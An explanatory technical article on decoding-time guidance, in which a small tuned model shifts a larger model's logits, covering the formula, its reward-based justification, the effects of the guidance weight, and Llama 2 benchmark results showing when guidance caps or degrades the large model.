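# When a small steering model caps or degrades a larger model at decoding time

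## How a small model can steer a larger one as it writes

Decoding-time guidance is a family of methods that change what a language model writes without retraining it. A smaller model runs alongside the larger one, and its predictions shift the larger model's at every step. Developers use it mainly to make a large model follow instructions or refuse harmful requests when they cannot train the model to do so or do not want to pay for the training. It often works well, but it can also hold the large model near the small one's level or make it worse than it would be without guidance.

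The large model is the model being steered, and its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change. The guide is the small tuned model that steers it. Papers also call the guide an expert, a proxy or a guider.

### Predicting the next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

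> probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

Only the differences between logits affect the tokens' probabilities, so adding five to every logit changes nothing. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely.

The program running the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, and sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and the cycle starts again. Under greedy decoding, guidance that shifts the probabilities affects a given step only if it changes which token is most probable, while under sampling every shift changes the odds.

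Language models are typically trained in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large and varied body of text. Tuning is much shorter and uses selected examples of good answers or human judgements of which answer is better. A pretrained model with no tuning may continue a question with more questions, while a tuned one usually answers it. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) tests the common hypothesis that knowledge and skill come from pretraining and that tuning mostly filters them. If that is roughly right, a small model might supply the tuning and a large one the knowledge.

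### The formula

Direct tuning means training the large model's own weights with the same kind of training the guide received. Its effect on any one prediction is simply the tuned model's logits minus the original model's. Nobody can compute that difference without first tuning the large model, but the same difference is cheap to get from a small model. As Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, the method uses the small difference as a stand-in for the large one:

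> guided logits = large model's logits + α × (guide's logits − untuned guide's logits)

The untuned guide is the small model as it stood before tuning. The tuning shift is the guide's log-probability for a token minus the untuned guide's. Logits serve equally well in the formula, since they differ from log-probabilities only by a constant that softmax cancels. The multiplier α is the guidance weight: 0 means no guidance, 1 adds the shift as it stands, and larger values exaggerate it. The same rule in terms of probabilities is a multiplication:

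> guided probability ∝ large model's probability × (guide's probability ÷ untuned guide's probability)^α

This method assumes that tuning would have shifted the large model's logits in the same pattern as it shifted the small model's. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the formula to a different problem, forecasts that rely on events after the forecast date, and states the condition explicitly. If the difference between the large model and the target model it should imitate is linear in the logits, some choice of α and small models reproduces the target exactly. Otherwise the result is an approximation, and its quality has to be tested by experiment.

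The example below shows the arithmetic for a single decoding step. It uses a question from Mitchell and colleagues about the birthplace of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, who was born in Paris. The probabilities are invented, and the vocabulary is reduced to three tokens.

| Next token | Large model | Untuned guide | Guide | Tuning shift | Guided, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 | 0.03 |
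| Paris | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.44 | +0.57 | 0.82 |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.54 | +0.77 | 0.14 |

The large model alone would most likely give the year of birth, which is correct but doesn't answer the question. The guide alone would most likely give the wrong city. Tuning made the small model less likely to give a year when the question asks for a place, which appears as a large negative shift on "1955". The shift also slightly favors the wrong city over Paris, but the combined answer is still Paris because the large model gives Paris a much higher probability.

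Each such step takes three forward passes (runs of a network over the text so far), one each by the large model, the guide and the untuned guide. The program combines the logits, picks a token and appends it to all three texts. The texts can begin with different prompts. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave their guide a prompt in the chat format it was trained on and gave the two untuned models plain text.

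They also measured how much the extra passes slowed generation, using a guide with 7 billion parameters (learned weights). Generation took about 2.4 times as long as with a directly tuned model when the large model had 13 billion parameters, and about 1.5 times as long when it had 70 billion. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time on three processors was about as fast as the tuned model, but it required the extra hardware.

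The subtraction and addition work token by token, so all three models need the same vocabulary, though they need not come from the same family. If one model has a single token for "world" and another builds the word from "wor" and "ld", the second has no matching logit to combine with the first's. Hayase and colleagues solve this by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. For each possible next byte, their program sums the probabilities of the token sequences that match the text so far and continue with that byte. Every model then has predictions over the same 256 possible bytes, so their logits can be combined.

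### Where the method comes from and why people use it

The formula comes from *DExperts* (2021), by Liu, Sap and colleagues, who wanted to control the toxicity and sentiment of generated text. In the main toxicity test, their large model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters. For steering, they tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million inoffensive online comments and another, the "anti-expert", on about 160,000 toxic ones. They then added the logits of the first copy and subtracted those of the anti-expert, with α set to 2.

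In a test of 10,000 harmless prompts with 25 continuations each, GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts. Guidance cut this to 12 to 13%, whether the steering models were the size of GPT-2 Large or the smallest GPT-2. The inoffensive model writing by itself only reached 46%, so most of the reduction came from the contrast between the two steering models. Fluency fell somewhat as measured by perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to another language model. It rose from 25 to 32 with the larger steering models and to 38 with the smallest, though human raters found the text from the larger pair as fluent as GPT-2's own. The program also discarded the large model's least likely tokens before adding the shift. This probably helped, because it kept guidance from bringing back words that the large model had given very low probability.

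Mitchell and colleagues, and then Liu, Han and colleagues, replaced the toxic guide with an untuned one. The difference now contains everything the small model learned during tuning, so a method for controlling one attribute became a general substitute for tuning. Both groups left α at 1 in their main experiments.

Such a substitute is useful when outsiders can query a closed-weight model but not train it, because the formula needs only the model's output probabilities. Liu, Sap and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 in this way through OpenAI's interface, which returned log-probabilities for the top 100 tokens. By the time of *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, the interface to GPT-3.5 returned them for only the top five. According to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities often stop at 20 tokens or fewer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence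 for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Google withdrew them from its Gemini models starting with 3.0 Pro, and that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. For outsiders, guidance is therefore now mostly a method for models with open weights.

The main reason to steer a large model with a small one is to avoid the computation needed to tune the large one directly. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) gives the example of Tulu 3 405B, an open model whose reinforcement-learning stage alone took 11,776 hours of H100 processor time. Tuning a small model takes a fraction of that time, many tuned small models are free to download, and the same small model can guide any number of large ones. An operator can also adjust the strength of guidance between requests by changing α, whereas a directly tuned model would need another round of training.

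Experiments in the literature use four methods, not all of which rely on the formula. Adding a tuning shift, the method described so far, uses a guide and an untuned guide. Averaging takes a weighted mean of the large model's and the guide's probabilities. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* that this gives the same results as choosing one of the two models at random for each token and sampling from it alone. Scoring with a small reward model, as in *GenARM* (2024) by Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, uses a model trained on human preferences to score each token, then adds the weighted score to the large model's log-probability, with no untuned guide to subtract. Handing over single tokens, the approach of Fei and colleagues, lets the guide supply the next token whenever the large model's most probable token falls below a set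 probability. The large model writes the rest by itself.

### Three comparisons

Whatever the form, a score for the guided model means little until it stands beside three others.

The large model alone is the obvious comparison. If the guided model scores worse than that on some measure, this is degradation. Against the guide alone the test is whether the large model contributes anything. Capping means that the guided model scores little or no better than the guide by itself, so that the guide's ability sets the limit. Direct tuning shows what the guidance is supposed to imitate, and Liu, Han and colleagues turn that comparison into a fraction:

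> gap closed = (guided − large model alone) ÷ (directly tuned − large model alone)

A value of 100% means guidance did as well as direct tuning, and a negative value means guidance made the model worse, provided that direct tuning helped. Here is an invented system with scores out of 100 on four tests.

| Test | Large model alone | Guide alone | Guided | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
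| Arithmetic | 40 | 62 | 63 | 80 | 58% |
| Chat | 5 | 78 | 78 | 80 | 97% |
| Coding | 40 | 62 | 76 | 80 | 90% |
| Trivia | 70 | 50 | 64 | 80 | −60% |

In arithmetic, the guided model beats the large model by 23 points, but it is capped because the guide alone scores 62, only one point lower, without the computation needed to run the large model. The chat result is more misleading, because the guided model closes 97% of the gap, more than on any other test, even though the large model adds nothing. This happens whenever the small tuned model is nearly as good as the large tuned one, so a high figure for gap closed doesn't rule out capping. Coding is the only test where the guided model clearly benefits from both the guide and the large model. In trivia, it scores well above the guide but is still degraded, because the large model scores higher without guidance.

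A combined system can be capped or degraded on one measure but not on another. In the same experiment, *DExperts* made GPT-2 much less toxic but worsened its perplexity.

Hayase and colleagues' results include a case of capping with real models. They used a tuned OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to guide Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, Llama alone won 0.9% of the time, while the guide alone and the guided model each won 33.5%. The guided model only equaled the guide on this test, although they describe it as consistently outperforming both the guide and the large model.

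On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, Llama alone scored 55.3%, the guide 51.9% and the two together 76.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama scored 27.8%, the guide 35.2% and the two together 59.5%. Llama's MMLU score is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of the gain probably comes from getting it to give answers it already had the knowledge for in the required form. The comparison doesn't include a Llama tuned directly with OLMo's recipe, so we can't calculate how much of the gain from direct tuning the guide achieves.

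## What the guidance weight does to the combined prediction

The usual justification for adding a small model's tuning shift to a large model's logits comes from reinforcement learning. On this view, the shift represents the reward from tuning, and adding it to another model's logits applies the same reward to that model. The derivation also gives the guidance weight, α, a precise meaning.

### The tuning shift as a reward

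In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a language model to earn a high reward, a number that rates each answer, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before tuning. Mitchell and colleagues treat all tuning as if it worked this way. The quantity to maximise is

> average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ untuned model)

The KL divergence measures the drift. For each answer, take the log of its probability after tuning divided by its probability before, then average over the answers the tuned model gives. The result is zero if tuning changed nothing. The number β sets the price of drift. Without a penalty, the model would do best by always giving the single answer with the highest reward. With one, the optimum is

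> tuned probability of an answer = untuned probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Taking logs and moving one term across gives

> log(tuned probability) − log(untuned probability) = reward ÷ β − log Z

The left side is the tuning shift for a whole answer. Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The difference between their shifts is the difference between their rewards, divided by β.

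Suppose an untuned model gives two answers with equal probability, the better one earns a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the odds on the better answer by exp(2), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The log probabilities of the two answers shift by +0.57 and −1.43. These shifts differ by 2, so the probabilities before and after tuning are enough to recover the reward gap divided by β. Applying the same shifts to a large model that already gave the better answer 80% of the time would raise that probability to 97%, the same result as tuning the large model on that reward with that penalty.

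Multiplying the shift by α multiplies the reward by α, which is equivalent to dividing β by α. An α of 2 therefore imitates training with half the penalty, and an α of 0.5 imitates training with twice the penalty. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the special case in which the steered model is the untuned guide itself, so all the networks are the same size.

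They also checked it against retraining. They tuned a summarisation model, T5-Large, with β at 0.1, then used values of α from 0.5 to 10 to imitate other penalties. They also trained a separate model from scratch at each of those penalties and had a stronger model, PaLM 2, judge summaries for 1,000 queries. The guided and retrained models agreed well, even with α above 1.

A high α can lower the overall quality of answers, as a low penalty is known to do. In a smaller test, Liu, Guo and colleagues rewarded a model only for writing summaries of a certain length. As α rose, more of the summaries had the right length, but their overall quality fell. A reward usually captures only part of what people want from an answer, and raising α improves that part while the rest gets worse.

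The derivation does not guarantee that the reward recovered from the small pair suits the large model. As Mitchell and colleagues note, every tuned model is the optimum for some reward, because the reward can be defined as the log of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities. The derivation therefore covers models tuned on example answers or trained without any KL penalty, but it would also hold for a badly tuned guide. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, distinguish between the choice of which tokens to favour, which the small pair fixes, and the choice of starting point, which the large model fixes.

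### Normalising at each token

The formula for whole answers needs Z, a sum over every possible answer, which no program can compute, so in practice the program applies the shift one token at a time and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at each step.

At any single step this is not an approximation. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, show that the guided prediction is the exact optimum of

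> average tuning shift − (1 ÷ α) × KL(prediction ‖ large model's prediction)

The proof rewrites this quantity, for any candidate prediction, as a constant minus 1/α times the KL divergence between the candidate and the guided prediction. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two predictions are identical, so the guided prediction maximizes the quantity. The penalty has strength 1/α and pulls towards the large model rather than towards either small one.

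The error comes from chaining the steps together. Suppose an answer has two tokens, an opening (A or B) and then a result (right or wrong). The large model picks each opening half the time. It gives the right result with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, so without guidance it is right half the time. Before tuning, the small model gave every option a probability of 0.5. Tuning raised its probability of the right result to 0.9 after either opening and left the openings unchanged. Its shift is therefore zero on the openings, while on the results it multiplies the probability of the right one by 1.8 and the wrong one by 0.2.

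With α at 1, normalising over whole answers gives opening A 82% of the probability, and the result is right 90% of the time. Normalising at each token leaves the openings at 50% each, and the result is right 74% of the time. Whole-answer normalisation favours A because the large model does well after that opening. With token-by-token normalisation, the opening is already chosen before that advantage enters the calculation.

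*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the general condition for a related case, raising one model's probabilities to a power. Doing this token by token matches doing it over whole answers only if the normalising constants from all the steps have the same product for every possible answer. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains that the token-by-token version favours a token with many mediocre continuations over one with a single excellent continuation. For guidance, the condition holds when α is 1 and the large model is the same network as the untuned guide, because the combined prediction is then the same as the tuned guide's. It generally fails when the large model and the guide differ in size.

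A well-trained guide's shift partly accounts for how the rest of the answer will go. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) shows that a language model's logits act as estimates of the long-run value of each possible next token, for some reward. *TreeBoN* (2024) explains that the ideal shift on a token is therefore proportional to how much the token changes the expected value of the finished answer. But that expectation assumes the small model will write the rest. In the example, the small model does equally well after either opening, so its shift there is zero, even though the choice greatly affects how well the large model does.

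How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found a large discrepancy in a toy experiment. They multiplied GPT-2's predictions after "My favorite physicist is" by its predictions after "My favorite author is", to find people who were both. They then compared the scores of 200 completions with GPT-2's own probabilities after a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. Scores normalised over whole completions had a correlation of 0.958 with those probabilities, while scores normalised at each token had a correlation of 0.090, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The token-by-token version gave too much weight to "a great guy", which begins with a word that fits both prompts, and too little to "Carl Sagan".

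That experiment used an old, small model and had no untuned guide to subtract. The agreement between guided and retrained summarisers is more encouraging and comes from a setup closer to real guidance, since the guided models also normalised at each token. But those models combined networks of the same size, where the approximation works best. Chan and colleagues reduce the error by keeping several partial answers at once and replacing weak ones with copies of stronger ones, which requires more computation.

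### The same formula, starting from the guide

At α = 1, the three sets of logits can also go in a different order:

> guided logits = guide's logits + (large model's logits − untuned guide's logits)

Liu, Han and colleagues point out that the bracket is the quantity used in contrastive decoding, which Li, Holtzman and colleagues introduced in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022). That method uses a large and a small pretrained model, neither of them tuned, such as OPT with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. It picks the tokens that the large model rates most highly relative to the small one. In one example, the large model gave the correct continuation, "1961", a probability of only 0.1 and gave much of the remaining probability to place names already in the text. The small model was even more likely to repeat those names, so the contrast favoured "1961".

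Guidance can be read as starting with the guide's prediction and correcting it with what the larger model learned in pretraining that the smaller one did not. If the two untuned models agree, there is no correction. For example, if both give a token a probability of 0.6 and tuning moves the small model to 0.2, the guided probability at α = 1 is also 0.2. The large model contributes nothing at that token, even if it is a hundred times the size of the guide.

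Capping occurs because the guided model can outscore the guide only where the two untuned models disagree in a way that helps with the task. Liu, Han and colleagues use this to explain their results on code, where a larger model usually added nothing to a guide already specialised in programming.

Some direct evidence suggests that agreement is normal. When Mitchell and colleagues compared the guide's predictions with the guided ones, they found little difference at most tokens and a very large difference at a few. In a sample answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of those few tokens was part of the calorie figure. They used this pattern to speed up generation by having the guide draft several tokens, which the other two models then check in one pass. With Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters, this was nearly 2.5 times as fast, which would be impossible if the checks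 rejected most of the guide's tokens. A large model can still matter a great deal if the few tokens it changes contain the facts.

For other values of α, the regrouping becomes

> guided logits = (1 − α) × large model's logits + α × (guided logits at α = 1)

As α rises from 0 to 1, the combined prediction moves from the large model's prediction to the corrected guide's. Above 1, it moves past the corrected guide's prediction, and the large model's weight becomes negative.

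### When guidance overturns the large model's choice

Suppose the large model's most probable token is R and a competitor is W. The log-odds of R over W are the log of R's probability divided by W's. Guidance adds α times R's shift to one side and α times W's shift to the other, so R stays ahead only if

> large model's log-odds of R over W > α × (shift on W − shift on R)

With a full vocabulary, this condition must hold against every competing token. Dividing the left side by the bracket gives the value of α at which the leading token changes.

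Let the large model give the right token 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so its log-odds are log(9), or 2.20. Tuning moved the guide from 0.5 on each to 0.05 on the right token and 0.95 on the wrong one. The shifts are −2.30 and +0.64, a gap of 2.94. The right token loses its lead at α = 2.20 ÷ 2.94, or about 0.75. In a second, helpful case, the large model gives the right token only 0.3, and tuning raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 in the guide. There the right token takes the lead at an α of about 0.61. These are the right token's probabilities in both cases:

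| α | Harmful shift | Helpful shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.87 |

At α = 1, guidance corrects one token and makes the other wrong. At α = 0.5, it keeps both of the large model's choices, so greedy decoding gives the same output as without guidance. Under sampling, however, the first wrong token appears 33% of the time instead of 10%. Only an α between 0.61 and 0.75 gets both tokens right. I chose these numbers so that such a range exists, but often there won't be one.

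The harm depends on how far tuning moved the guide, not on how often the guide is wrong. If the small model had given the right token a probability of 0.05 both before and after tuning, the shift would be zero and the large model's 0.9 would stand. Yu and colleagues observe more generally that the subtraction removes whatever the two small models have in common, including gaps in their knowledge. A guide with very little knowledge can therefore be harmless, but it can do damage if tuning made it confident about things it hasn't learned.

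The large model's confidence matters just as much. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same harmful shift overturns its choice only when α exceeds about 1.56, and at α = 1 the right token keeps a probability of 0.84. A larger model is therefore safer from a given guide only on tokens where the extra size makes it surer of the right answer. A fixed α applies to every token, however confident the model is, which is why some rules vary α from token to token. Liu, Han and colleagues varied α on Llama 2 and found that the best setting also depends on the measure.

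### Very large weights

As α increases, the influence of the large model and the KL penalty fades, and the prediction collapses onto the token with the highest ratio of guide probability to untuned guide probability. Yu and colleagues derive this limit. It differs from the guide's own prediction because the untuned guide's logits grow along with the guide's, and the winning token may be one that the guide itself would almost never write.

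A large model might give a common token a probability of 0.6 and a rare one 0.0001. Tuning the guide might raise its probability for the common token from 0.25 to 0.75, a ratio of 3, and for the rare one from 0.00001 to 0.001, a ratio of 100. The tuned guide still makes the common token 750 times as likely as the rare one. The guided odds in favour of the common token are 180 to 1 at α = 1 and 5.4 to 1 at α = 2. The rare token overtakes it near α = 2.5, and at α = 3 it is about six times as likely.

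Generated text breaks down at high values of α. Liu, Guo and colleagues asked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, how to make a fake credit card. With α at 0 it gave instructions, and at 1 it advised against the idea. At 10 it still refused, but words ran together and the sentences began to lose coherence. In another test, PaLM 2 had to rewrite arguments as prose without adding new claims. It invented less as α rose to 2, but at 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters.

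Ratios between tiny probabilities cause problems even without a large α. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", a nonsensical continuation with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ in their large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the small one. Both probabilities are practically zero, but their ratio is nearly 40,000, and the token received the highest contrast of any. To prevent this, they discard every token whose probability in the large model is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. This would also remove the rare token in the example above, since its probability of 0.0001 is far below the cutoff of 0.06.

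The guidance formula also includes the contrast between the two untuned models, so Mitchell and colleagues tested a gentler filter on Llama 2 that ignored this contrast for tokens outside the smallest set holding 95% of the guide's probability. Factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289, but rose to 0.352 with a 90% threshold. Helpfulness hardly changed. At α = 1, rare tokens were not much of a problem for that system, probably because the guide's own low probabilities already made them unlikely in the combined prediction.

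A filter with a strict cutoff on the large model's probabilities could block useful changes along with nonsense, because guidance is sometimes meant to promote a token that has a very low probability under the large model. For example, Liu, Han and colleagues used a guide trained to put four hash marks before the final answer to a mathematics problem, and more than 99.7% of the guided solutions followed this format.

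### How averaging differs

Averaging the two models' probabilities, by contrast, gives exactly the guide's prediction when the guide has all the weight. At any weight, each token's probability stays between the two models' probabilities for it. In the harmful case above, an equal average gives the right token a probability of 0.475, halfway between the large model's 0.9 and the guide's 0.05.

Averaging also limits how much the combination can improve. Chan and colleagues show that if a program draws whole answers from a weighted average of two models, its expected accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, so it cannot beat the better one. In their tests, methods that averaged token by token scored below the mean of the two models. Multiplying probabilities does not have this limit. If the large model gives the right token a probability of 0.6, and tuning raised the guide's probability for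 that token from 0.5 to 0.8, the guided probability at α = 1 is 0.86, higher than either model's. This happens because multiplication accumulates the two models' separate evidence for the token.

The tuning shift can give the right token a higher probability than either model does, but it can also give it a lower one. In the harmful case at α = 2, the right token's probability is 0.02, lower than the guide's 0.05. Averaging therefore suits someone who mainly wants to limit the damage, while the tuning shift offers larger gains and larger losses.

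### Small errors over a long answer

A small change at each token can have a much larger effect over a whole answer. If all 100 tokens of an answer have to be right, and each is right with probability 0.99, the answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

Suppose the large model alone gets each token right with probability 0.999, and guidance at α = 1 multiplies the odds of a wrong token by ten. Each token is still right 99% of the time, so a test of single-token answers would show little harm, but the chance of a correct 100-token answer falls from 90% to 37%. At α = 0.5, the odds of an error rise about threefold and that chance is 73%. For a 1,000-token answer, the large model alone would succeed 37% of the time, and with guidance at α = 1 it would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts.

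These figures assume that errors are independent and that any error makes the answer wrong. In practice, many errors do less harm, because most tokens have acceptable alternatives and a model can sometimes correct a mistake. Karan and Du cite work showing that a few decisive tokens often determine whether an answer is correct. If only ten of the 100 tokens are decisive, the chance of success at 0.99 each is 90%. The damage from a given α therefore depends on how many decisive tokens an answer contains and whether the harmful shifts fall on them, so a setting that works for short factual replies may be too strong for a long chain of reasoning.

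## Llama 2 guided by its own 7B chat, code and task models

Mitchell and colleagues used the guidance formula mainly to study what pretraining and tuning each contribute. Liu, Han and colleagues called it proxy-tuning and tested it on standard benchmarks. Later papers, including those by Fei and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues, use proxy-tuning as a baseline or starting point.

Most of their experiments use Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in July 2023. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the comparisons between scores matter more than the scores themselves. Llama 2 suited the experiments because Meta released it with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B), each size both untuned and as a chat model. The larger chat models show what direct tuning achieves.

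In every Llama 2 experiment, the tuned guide is a 7B model, the untuned guide is plain Llama 2 7B, and the large model is plain Llama 2 13B or 70B. The value of α is 1 except in one test that varies it.

### The chat guide

Meta trained the Llama 2 chat models on 27,540 written example answers, then used reinforcement learning based on human comparisons of answers (*Llama 2*, 2023). It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons itself, focusing on helpfulness and safety. We should therefore expect the 7B chat model to be better at guiding a larger model to answer politely and refuse abusive requests than to do arithmetic.

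Liu, Han and colleagues used four benchmarks:

- AlpacaFarm has 805 open-ended instructions. GPT-4 judges whether each answer is better than one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.
- GSM is a shorter name for GSM8K, the school mathematics test.
- ToxiGen gives the model a list of hateful statements about a group of people, and a classifier checks whether the model adds more.
- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It comes in a multiple-choice version and an open version, which counts answers that are both true and informative.

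The prompts contained no worked examples, because the chat models often failed to follow the format of examples. All the models used greedy decoding.

| Test | Large model | Alone | Guide alone | Guided | Directly tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, % won | 13B | 2.1 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 95% |
| AlpacaFarm, % won | 70B | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM, % correct | 13B | 6.6 | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 77% |
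| GSM, % correct | 70B | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 13B | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 99.9% |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 70B | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 13B | 38.6 | 55.9 | 57.4 | 61.6 | 82% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 70B | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open | 13B | 49.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 | 80.4 | 105% |
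| TruthfulQA, open | 70B | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The paper's best-known result is that guidance closes 88% of the gap at 70B. Recomputing the averages from the published scores gives 87.3% at 70B, where the paper reports 88.1%, and 91.8% at 13B, where it reports 91.1%. The differences are slightly more than rounding can explain, but they don't affect the conclusions.

The average hides large differences between tasks. At 70B, guidance almost matched direct tuning on toxicity and instruction following, but it closed only about half the gap in arithmetic and two thirds in multiple choice. The 121% on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA raises the average, which falls to 83% if that result is counted as 100%.

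The 7B chat model alone does surprisingly well by the same measure. If its scores replace the guided ones, the average gap closed is 76% at 70B and 87% at 13B, without running a large model. Guidance therefore added about 11 percentage points at 70B and fewer than 5 at 13B. It could add nothing on ToxiGen, because the 7B chat model already had a perfect score.

Liu, Han and colleagues correctly report that the guided models beat the guide everywhere except on ToxiGen, where the difference is 0.1 points. But some of the margins at 13B are tiny. The lead is 0.9 points on AlpacaFarm, about seven answers out of 805, and 0.7 points on open TruthfulQA, about six out of 817. In practice, the guide's ability capped the 13B model on both.

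### What a larger large model added

Going from a 13B to a 70B model with the same guide raised every guided score, but usually by much less than it raised the directly tuned score. On GSM, the larger model raised the score by 19.4 points with direct tuning and 5.6 with guidance. On multiple choice, the gains were 6.7 and 1.8 points. On AlpacaFarm, however, the gain was slightly smaller with direct tuning (3.1 points) than with guidance (4.6), though the directly tuned models had little room left to improve.

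The share of the gap that guidance closed on GSM fell from 77% to 53%, even though the guided score rose, because the gain from direct tuning grew much more than the gain from guidance. The gain from guidance rose from 19.8 to 22.4 points, while the gain from direct tuning rose from 25.8 to 42.2. A larger steered model can therefore score higher and still fall further short of what direct tuning would achieve.

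Guidance beat direct tuning on open TruthfulQA at both sizes. The guided 70B model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the 70B chat model, and its answers were informative almost as often. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some of its knowledge, which guidance leaves intact.

The other scores only weakly support the idea that guidance preserves knowledge better than direct tuning. The 7B chat model scored 81.3 on the open test, higher than the 13B chat model (80.4) and the 70B chat model (79.6), so part of the advantage over direct tuning may come from using a guide that does well on this test. If guidance preserved knowledge better, we would also expect it to help in multiple choice, where the model has to pick the true statement, but the guided 70B model scored 9 points below the directly tuned one.

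Differences in prompts also complicate the comparison on TruthfulQA. The chat models received a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that told them not to share false information and to explain when a question made no sense, but the untuned models did not. The shift on this test therefore reflects both the instructions and the tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues found that the instructions greatly improved the chat models' performance.

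### How much arithmetic the large model could already do

The 70B model is much better at GSM problems than its score of 9.6 suggests. Much of the gain from guidance comes from getting the model to show its working. In one published example about selling duck eggs, the unguided 13B model replied "$16" with no working, while the guided one worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, $18.

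A few examples in the prompt can do the same. *Llama 2* reports that the untuned 70B model solved 56.8% of GSM problems after seeing eight worked examples. *GPT-Fathom* (2023), an independent comparison, found 56.4% for the 70B model, 28.6% for the 13B and 17.2% for the 7B. Both figures for the untuned 70B model are above the chat model's 51.8% and well above the guided 70B model's 32.0%.

The two scores come from different prompts, and the guided model might also do better with another one, so this isn't degradation by the usual definition. Fei and colleagues did get a higher score from the guided model when they reran the method with the same Llama 2 models and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The guided 70B model solved 42.5% of a sample of 200 GSM problems, compared with 10.0% for the large model alone and 48.5% for the 70B chat model. This closes about 84% of the gap, compared with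 53% in the original experiment, so the result depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Even so, a prompt with three example answers and no guide scored higher, at 47.3%.

Across eleven benchmarks in that rerun, the guided 70B model averaged 53.2%, while the large model alone averaged 33.8%, the guide 42.5% and the chat model 56.7%. But on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the large model alone scored 78.3%, the guided model 69.5% and the 7B guide 54.1%. The guided score again comes from 200 questions, with a standard error of about three points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the drop. Guidance seems to have degraded the large model on a test where it already did well alone.

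### The code guide

For programming, Liu, Han and colleagues replaced the chat guide with Code Llama 7B Python. Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Code Llama* that this model began as Llama 2 7B. Meta then trained it on another 500 billion tokens, mostly code, and on 100 billion more, mostly Python. Llama 2's pretraining included only 80 billion tokens of code. "Tuning" understates this extra training, since the guide had been trained on several times as much code as the large models it steered.

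The experiment used CodexEval, better known as HumanEval, which has 164 problems that each require a short Python function. It also used 200 problems from DS-1000, a set of data-science problems from the website Stack Overflow. The scores give the percentage of problems for which at least one of ten sampled programs passes the tests. No 70B code model existed at the time for comparison.

| Test | Large model | Alone | Guide alone | Guided | Directly tuned |
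|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 |
| CodexEval | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | none |
| DS-1000 | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 |
| DS-1000 | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | none |

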